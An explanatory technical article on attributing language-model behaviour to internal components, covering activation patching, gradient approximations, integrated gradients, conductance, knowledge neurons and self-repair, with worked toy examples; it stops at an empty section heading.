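# From input attribution to attribution over internal components

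## Background on components, interventions and gradients

Attribution divides responsibility for a neural network's output among the things that produced it. Originally, these were parts of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a reference input. The features are words or pieces of words for a text model, and pixels for an image classifier, where the result is a heat map over the picture.

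Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such a map can highlight the pixels that mattered without revealing how the network represents those pixels or uses them from one layer to the next. The same formulas can also score units deep inside the model, because the output is a function of every intermediate value the network computes as well as of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, now use such scores to find the parts of a language model that drive a particular behaviour.

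### A network as a graph of components

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats a network as a graph whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one component to another when the output of the first feeds directly into the second. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network, so a component can be a whole layer or a single neuron. A component's activation is the value or vector it computes on a given input.

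Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture underlying ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position is the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it. They only add to it, so that after layer $\ell$ it holds

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

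where $h_0$ is the initial token vector and the two terms in the sum are what the two halves of layer $k$ contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The sum is convenient for attribution because each component's contribution is a separate term, which an experimenter can swap for something else.

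The attention half of a layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score for that pair. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

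The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. Newer models use more elaborate attention and MLP blocks, but these also add their results to a residual stream.

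Before each block reads the stream, a normalization layer subtracts the vector's mean and divides by a measure of its spread. Many papers omit this step from their formulas because, for a fixed input, it amounts to little more than multiplying by a constant. But when an experimenter changes one component, the spread changes too, and with it the scaling of everything else at that position. At the end of the network, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

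### One sentence, two prompts and a metric

An attribution needs a behaviour to explain, and the one the field has used most is indirect object identification, a small task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the next word should be "Mary". To predict this, a model has to register that John has already appeared twice and pick the other name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because its single-token answer is easy to score, its templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a body of earlier findings to compare with.

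The metric is the single number whose change we want to explain. Here it is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Many parts of the model raise the logits of all names because a name fits at this point in the sentence, and taking the difference cancels whatever raises both logits equally.

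Comparing the original sentence, called the clean prompt, with a second, corrupted prompt does the same kind of cancelling inside the network. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) create the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". Mary and John are then about equally likely, and the metric drops to near zero. Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and length, and need a name at the end, so components that respond only to these shared properties behave much the same on both.

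Other corruptions are possible, and they identify different components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with a sentence about the Louvre finds the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation finds the ones that deal with language. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the repeated name in the name task, swapping in the other name and adding random noise to the repeated name's vector, and finds that they flag different sets of attention heads. A component's score therefore always depends on the metric and the prompt pair, and it is risky to quote the score without them.

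### Ablation and activation patching

The direct way to find out whether a component matters is to change it and observe the effect. Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and they suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average as a built-in offset. They instead used the component's average activation over a set of reference sentences. This mean ablation removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head outputs, but preserves what stays constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name.

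Activation patching takes the replacement from another prompt. In one common version the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the activation of component $n$, then runs it on the clean prompt and records the metric $M$. A third run uses the clean prompt again, but with the saved value written over $n$'s activation and everything downstream recomputed. The effect of the component is the change in the metric:

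$$I(n) = M\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - M(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Suppose the metric is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and patching one head lowers it from 3.5 to 2.1. The head's effect is −1.4, or 40% of the gap between the two prompts. The experiment also works in reverse, with a clean activation restored in the corrupted run.

Each component needs its own run, because patching two heads in the same run would measure their joint effect, which cannot in general be divided between them afterwards. The number of runs therefore grows in proportion to the number of components and, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes, the number of prompts. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing each connection between components takes more runs, since Hanna and colleagues count 32,491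 connections in the same model. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each position. At a thousand runs per second, patching them all for one prompt pair would take about a month.

### Gradients as a shortcut

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is a list of slopes, one for each entry of the activation, that measure how fast the metric changes as that entry changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes these slopes for every activation in a single backward pass. This makes the gradient an attractive substitute for billions of separate runs.

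The link between the two is the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a function as a straight line near the current point. If patching would move an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The left side is the true effect, which requires an intervention to measure. The right side is the dot product of the gradient and the planned change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the difference between the two. The terms the approximation omits shrink with the square of $\delta$, so the estimate is very accurate when $\delta$ is small enough. In patching, however, the difference between the two prompts determines the size of $\delta$, so the experimenter cannot choose to make it small.

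Different choices of $\delta$ give different scores. Setting $\delta = -a$ simulates deleting the component, and the estimated loss is then the gradient times the activation. For input features, this score is called gradient times input and is among the oldest in the field. It comes from linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction, and it is exact for those models. Setting $\delta$ to the difference between the corrupted and clean activations gives attribution patching, a fast estimate of activation patching.

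The best-known failure of such a score is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises linearly until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. If $x$ moves from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and $x$ is responsible for the whole change. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so any score that multiplies by that slope assigns $x$ zero. The softmax in an attention head also has flat regions. Once one position has nearly all the weight, small changes to the attention scores barely affect the weights, although a large change could shift the weight to another position.

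### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. Their method collects the slope at every point on the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, instead of only at the end. The baseline stands for the absence of the thing under study, such as a black image or an all-zero word vector. The score for feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

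where $F$ is the network's output. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the right answer.

In general, the scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of gradient computations at 20 to 300, so the method takes more computation than a single gradient but far less than patching every component. The same formula works on internal activations, with another activation as the baseline. A related quantity, conductance, measures how much of an input attribution flows through a given hidden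 neuron.

### Trust, speed and the meaning of "important"

Interventions are generally more reliable than gradients but take far more compute. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls interventions the gold standard for locating a behaviour, but acknowledges that sweeping a large model with them takes a prohibitive amount of compute. It describes gradients as a local proxy, which researchers typically check by intervening on the highest-ranked components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) similarly notes that backpropagation scores all components in parallel, but that the scores can be unreliable approximations of causal effects. Much of the research on component attribution aims to match the quality of interventions while using little more compute than a gradient requires.

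More computing power would settle only part of this. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point along the straight path. Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, switches the numbers on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each number half the credit. Both answers add up to the change of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, thought the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

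Exact patching has a version of the same problem. The effect of one component often depends on the state of the others, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that because of these interactions, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run ranks components differently from restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. Neither ranking contains approximation error. The rankings agree when everything downstream of the component is linear, which is also when the gradient estimate is exact. In a real transformer, one has to decide whether "important" means that the output is sensitive to the component, that the behaviour fails without it, or that restoring it is enough to bring the behaviour back.

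## Scoring hidden neurons with internal influence and conductance

Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients to score only inputs. In 2018, two groups independently extended the idea to neurons inside a network. Both considered the existing neuron scores poor, but they proposed different replacements.

The simplest score for a neuron is its activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out that a ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, so this score cannot separate neurons that support a prediction from neurons that count against it. A highly active neuron may also have little effect, because its outgoing weights may be close to zero. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared activation with their own score on VGG16, an image classifier. They scored the 4,096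 neurons of one layer, kept those with the strongest scores, set the rest to zero, and used the result as a detector for a single class. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaw images, the best detector built from highly active neurons recognised 21%, and the best one built with the group's own score recognised 71%. None of the three produced false alarms.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient accounts for its outgoing weights. But a saturated neuron still scores zero, and a neuron that has just begun to affect the output can get far too much credit.

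### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues cut the network $f$ in two at a hidden layer. The lower part $h$ turns an input $x$ into the layer's activations $z$, and the upper part $g$ turns those into the output. The analyst then makes two choices. The quantity of interest is the number to explain, such as the score for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible". It plays the same role as the metric in patching. The distribution of interest, $P$, says which inputs to average over: one image, all images of a class, or a whole dataset. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is its average gradient over that distribution:

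$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx.$$

For a single image, internal influence is the gradient. If $P$ is uniform over the straight line from a baseline to the input, the result resembles integrated gradients, but without multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. When the quantity of interest was the sports car score minus the convertible score, the most influential unit in a middle layer of VGG16 responded to the car's hard top, which makes sense because a hard top helps distinguish a sports car from a convertible.

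Leino and colleagues also prove that their measure is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. One is that the score may depend only on how the model behaves on inputs that $P$ covers. This is an advantage because a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data is unpredictable. Another is that in a linear model the influence of a feature equals its coefficient. This condition makes the score a slope rather than a slope times a value, so the uniqueness proof cannot show whether a slope is the right thing to measure.

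### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues started from the integrated gradients of the inputs and calculated how much of each one flows through a given neuron $y$. For input feature $i$ and baseline $x'$, the conductance of $y$ is

$$\text{Cond}_i^y(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. This version shows what the neuron responds to. In an image classifier, for instance, they found one filter whose conductance fell on patches of glare and another whose conductance fell on red regions. Summing over all input features gives the total conductance, $\text{Cond}^y$, which measures how much the neuron matters.

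The product of derivatives comes from the chain rule. If every route from input to output passes through a layer with neurons $y_1, \dots, y_m$, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_i - x'_i$ and integrating along the path shows that the conductances of the layer's neurons for feature $i$ add up to that feature's integrated gradient. Summing over the features then gives $F(x) - F(x')$, so completeness holds for each such layer separately. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every MLP, so the conductances of a single MLP layer's neurons need not add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

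Computed directly from this definition, conductance requires the derivative of each neuron with respect to each input feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that this scaled badly and limited one of their main tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the difficulty with a few lines of algebra. On the straight path, $x_i(\alpha) = x'_i + \alpha(x_i - x'_i)$, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is simply $dx_i/d\alpha$. Moving the sum over features inside the integral gives

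$$\text{Cond}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The bracket is the chain rule again: it is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the whole input moves. What remains is path integrated gradients, the version of the method that allows any path, applied to the hidden layer as if that layer were the input. The input moves in a straight line, while the hidden activations follow whatever curve the network produces. In code, with $x^{(k)} = x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')$, the integral becomes

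$$\text{Cond}^y \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\left[y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\right].$$

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass to cover every neuron in the network. Shrikumar and colleagues called this form neuron integrated gradients.

### Three networks small enough to work by hand

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for conductance using toy networks in which the input $x$ affects the output $z$ only through one hidden unit $y$. In these networks, $y$ should get credit for the entire change in the output.

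Gradient times activation, internal influence and conductance score the hidden neuron $y$ differently when $y = 2x$, the output is $z = \min(y, 1)$, and $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1. (The paper prints max, but its numbers are correct only with min.) The output rises from 0 to 1. At the input, $y$ is 2 and the output is flat, so gradient times activation is $0 \times 2 = 0$. Along the path, the slope of $z$ with respect to $y$ is 1 until $x$ reaches ½ and 0 after that, so internal influence is ½. Conductance also multiplies the slope by the rate at which $y$ changes, which is 2, so it is 1.

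Gradient times activation can overshoot, as it does for $y = x$ and $z = \max(y - 1, 0)$ at an input of 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times too large. The input has to be past the threshold of 1, because at the paper's input of $1 - \varepsilon$ the gradient is zero and nothing overshoots. Finally, with $y = -x$ and $z = y$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The slope of $z$ with respect to $y$ is +1 everywhere, so internal influence has the opposite sign from the change in output.

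| Network and input (baseline 0) | Change in output | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y=2x$, $z=\min(y,1)$, $x=1$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $y=x$, $z=\max(y-1,0)$, $x=1.1$ | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| $y=-x$, $z=y$, $x=1$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Leino and colleagues did not accept that these cases count against their measure. The criticism depends on completeness, which they saw no reason to require of a measure of sensitivity. They cite voting theory, where only one of the two standard indices of a voter's power adds up to a fixed total. The appropriate index depends on how independently the voters decide.

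The slopes are correct for the third network, since increasing $y$ would increase the output. But they are a poor way to rank neurons by how much they contributed to a prediction, because a neuron with a steep slope whose activation hardly changed will outrank one with a gentle slope whose activation changed a lot.

### Tests on image and sentiment classifiers

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the four scores on Inception, an image classifier from 2014, and on a small network that rates the sentiment of reviews. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they shaped later comparisons. They scored filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the input. In the ablation test, they removed filters one at a time on 100 inputs and correlated each filter's score with the change in the model's output. In another test, on Inception only, they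 picked the filters with the highest scores for a set of five image classes and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. The accuracies below cover four such sets.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, sentiment model | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
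| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation did best on the ablation test for both models. Dhamdhere and colleagues regarded this as an artefact because removing one filter while keeping the others is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the test favours a gradient score. The comparison is accurate, but "artefact" seems too dismissive. The effect of removing one filter is a real quantity, and gradient times activation is a first-order estimate of it, while conductance estimates a different quantity.

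The negative correlation for internal influence is harder to excuse. They trace it to the values of the word vectors, a factor that internal influence omits and that was mostly negative in this model.

Conductance did better when filters were removed in groups. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance filters out of 5,484 was enough to change Inception's prediction, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction on only 5 images. Gradient times activation has no matching figure, so the experiment doesn't show whether conductance picks better groups than that score, which takes less compute.

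Conductance also clearly outperformed the other methods in the classifier test when few filters were available. But a filter can carry information about a class that the network doesn't use in its decision, so high accuracy is only indirect evidence of importance.

### DeepLIFT on hidden neurons

Shrikumar and colleagues added DeepLIFT, a 2017 method that the conductance study had left out of its comparison. DeepLIFT also compares an input with a reference, but it needs no integration because it passes differences backwards through the network instead of slopes. Under its Rescale rule, the multiplier for a nonlinearity is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. For $\min(y, 1)$ with $y$ going from 0 to 2, the multiplier is ½, and ½ times 2 gives the correct score of 1 in a single pass. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles some cases in which both Rescale and integrated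 gradients fail. However, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function but are built differently.

They compared the methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 10% of neurons that differed most from their values on an all-black image and reset them to those values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for neuron integrated gradients with ten steps and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with both rules. In the first layer, the errors were closer, at 457.9 and 422.2 respectively. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and neuron integrated gradients took 564, though better batching would have narrowed that difference.

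Multiplying a single gradient by the neuron's change from the reference gave errors of 457.3 and 255.3, so integrating along the path brought no improvement here. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, since a single gradient is still vulnerable to saturation. They explain that completeness did not help because it guarantees that the scores of all neurons in a layer sum to the effect of resetting the whole layer, but does not cover resetting only a tenth of them.

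### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of integrated gradients on the neurons of a language model is a search for stored facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in text. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each MLP neuron by its effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer. If $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation, the score is

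$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha,$$

which they approximated with 20 steps. To filter out neurons that respond to wording or grammar, they kept only those that scored highly across many different phrasings of the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen by activation, the same operations lowered it by 1.5% and 1.3%.

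They then changed the output weights of about four neurons, which made BERT give a new answer of their choice for 34% of the facts they tried, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Zeroing the output weights of 20 neurons roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on prompts about people's birthplaces, but raised it by only 1% on other relations.

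The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability lost when that one neuron is set to zero. Since the neurons were selected by this score, zeroing them was almost guaranteed to lower the probability. Zeroing them also leaves about 70% of the probability in place, which fits poorly with the idea that these neurons store the fact. Text that wasn't used to select the neurons provides better support. Their activation averaged 0.485 on web sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, against 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. Facts about different relations also shared almost no neurons.

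Later papers mostly question how far the method extends. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) describes it as a technique for BERT's fill-in-the-blank task, whereas current chatbots generate long answers. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) discusses a related method that looks for neurons behind differences in how a model treats demographic groups. Suppressing these neurons worked in BERT-type models, but a single neuron in the lower layers of a large modern model tends to have little effect on the output, because many later operations transform its contribution. Low scores in those layers may be accurate, but they don't identify a small set of neurons to edit.

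### Moving one neuron or the whole input

The formulas for knowledge neurons and conductance look alike but measure different things. The knowledge-neuron formula moves one neuron from zero to its normal value while holding the input and all other neurons in its layer fixed. The score therefore equals the effect of ablating that neuron, apart from the error of the numerical sum. If the path starts from the neuron's value on a corrupted prompt instead of zero, the score equals the activation-patching effect with the sign reversed. Conductance moves the whole input, and every neuron changes with it.

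The single-neuron path and the whole-input path can give a neuron different scores. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons, $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = x$, and output $F = y_1 y_2$, with baseline 0 and input 1. Ablating $y_1$ takes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. The single-neuron path also gives 1, because $y_2$ is fixed at 1 and the slope with respect to $y_1$ is 1 throughout. On the whole-input path, $y_2$ equals $\alpha$, so the slope is $\alpha$, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives $y_1$ a conductance of ½.

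Now let $F = \min(y_1 + y_2, 1)$, so that either neuron alone is enough. Ablating one of them changes nothing, so its single-neuron score is 0, but its conductance is again ½. In both networks, conductance divides the total change of 1 between the two neurons. The single-neuron scores sum to 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, because each score measures the effect of ablating one neuron while the other stays active.

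Exact scores require a separate path for each neuron, though two forward passes can measure a single neuron's exact effect without any gradients. BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons, so taking 20 steps per neuron over nine prompts would require 6.6 million gradient computations per fact. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds, which is plausible only if their code varies many neurons together, most naturally a whole layer, so that they share backward passes. The scores in a layer would then sum to the effect of zeroing that layer, and an individual score would no longer equal the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

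### The choice of baseline

A path through the whole input also needs a starting point, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* when they applied neuron integrated gradients to a BERT model that judges whether a passage answers a search query. A neutral baseline should make "relevant" and "not relevant" equally probable. On the original inputs, the difference between the two probabilities averaged 1. Replacing every word vector with zeros lowered it only to 0.67, and replacing every token with padding lowered it to 0.21. They chose padding, the best of the options they tried, though the model still gave "relevant" the higher probability.

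*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a related problem with input attributions in large language models. Near an all-zero baseline, the model processes vectors unlike those in its training, and its gradients are large, so this part of the path dominates the integral. Early words in the prompt got inflated scores, which obscured the word that decided the answer. Conductance uses gradients along the same path, so it can be distorted in the same way. Starting from a realistic corrupted prompt avoids the artificial baseline, but the blends in the middle of the path are still not real text.

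### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still apply integrated gradients to neurons in current models. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) uses it to find neurons in Llama 3 that respond to grammatical categories. It keeps neurons that rank highly across many sentences, so one extreme score is not enough to select a neuron. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) replaces the probability of a single word with the summed log-probabilities of all the words in an answer, and uses negative scores to find neurons that hurt performance. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to pruning.

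"Integrated gradients" refers to several different calculations in this work. Arora, Wu and colleagues distinguish three versions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Two of them move the input in steps. Conductance, which they consider the most principled, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation during that step. IG-inputs averages the gradients first, then multiplies by the total change in the neuron's activation. The third version, IG-activations, moves the neuron's own activation instead of the input.

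IG-inputs matches conductance when the neuron's activation changes at a constant rate along the path, but otherwise it can miss part of the neuron's effect. For example, if the neuron is $y = x^2$ and the output is $F = y^2$, the output changes by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Conductance gives 1, but IG-inputs gives $1 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$.

*Matryoshka attribution* calls the IG-inputs formula "technically mathematically incorrect" and tests how much the error matters. It uses each formula to rank attention heads and MLP blocks on 12 combinations of task and model, then scores each ranking by how well the top-ranked components reproduce the model's behaviour at different circuit sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25. With five steps along the path, conductance averages 0.83 and IG-inputs 0.82, but the differences are larger on individual tasks. On the Mary-and-John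 task in Llama 3.1 8B, conductance scores 0.62 and IG-inputs 0.39, while on addition conductance scores 0.26 and IG-inputs 0.48. The number of steps matters far more than the choice of formula. Increasing it from five to ten raises the IG-inputs average from 0.82 to 1.30.

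## Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

Neuron scores conflict partly because "important" can mean that the output is sensitive to a component, that the component is necessary for the output, or that it is sufficient, and each meaning has its own test. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the component's activation affects the output.

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. An experimenter tests this by patching the component's corrupted value into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. A component is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. The test for this is to patch its clean value into the corrupted run, which they call denoising. Sufficiency is relative to the prompt pair, because a head that restores the right answer relies on everything the corrupted run still computes correctly.

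### Three small gates

Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. An AND gate, $f = ab$, outputs 1 only if both are 1. An OR gate, $f = a + b - ab$, outputs 1 if either is 1. An adder, $f = (a+b)/2$, adds 1/2 to the output for each component that is 1.

In the AND gate, setting $a$ to 0 in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal effect is 1. Setting $a$ to 1 in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0 because $b$ is still 0. The slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1 at the clean point. Integrated gradients averages this slope along the line $a = b = \alpha$, which gives $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$.

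In the OR gate, removing $a$ changes nothing because $b$ is still 1, but restoring $a$ alone is enough to make the output 1. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 at the clean point and also averages ½ along the line. The scores for $b$ are the same by symmetry.

| Gate | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Gradient at the clean point | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
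| AND, $ab$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| OR, $a+b-ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Adder, $(a+b)/2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Integrated gradients gives both components a score of ½ in all three gates. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but for the AND and OR gates ½ matches neither the removal effect nor the restoration effect. Taking more steps along the path can't help because the integrals are already exact. In each gate, the score is the average of the two effects, so it cannot distinguish a component that is necessary but not sufficient from one that is sufficient but not necessary.

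The gradient at the clean point equals the removal effect in every row only because each gate's output is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. If a gate saturated, the two would differ.

OR gates cause problems for any search that deletes components one at a time. If the search tests $a$ first, it can delete $a$ without loss, but $b$ then looks indispensable. Testing $b$ first reverses the result. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, 2025) argues that circuits vary between runs and omit key mechanisms because standard searches detect OR gates only in part. The paper proposes intervening in both directions, since the effects of removal and restoration together identify the gate.

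Denoising can also miss components that the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it, while restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. Restoring a late component can therefore recover the behaviour without revealing where most of the computation happened.

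### Total effects, direct effects and self-repair

Real language models contain something like an OR gate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. The total effect, which ablation measures, is the change in the output when one component changes and everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components are held at their clean values, so only the component's own term in the residual stream changes.

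For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation also removes information that later layers use. When the researchers replaced an attention layer's output with values from other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's original answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

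Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But Google DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

A gradient can agree with ablation even when there is self-repair. Suppose a component adds $x$ to the answer's logit and a later layer subtracts $0.7x$. The direct effect of removing the component is a loss of $x$, and the total effect is a loss of $0.3x$. The gradient also passes through the later layer, so the slope is 0.3, which predicts the same loss of $0.3x$ as ablation, much less than the direct effect.

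*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied individual heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

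Perhaps 30% of this repair came from the final normalization step alone. A head that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream increases the stream's spread, so ablating the head reduces the normalization divisor from $S$ to some $S'$ and amplifies everything that is left:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution.

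### The firing squad

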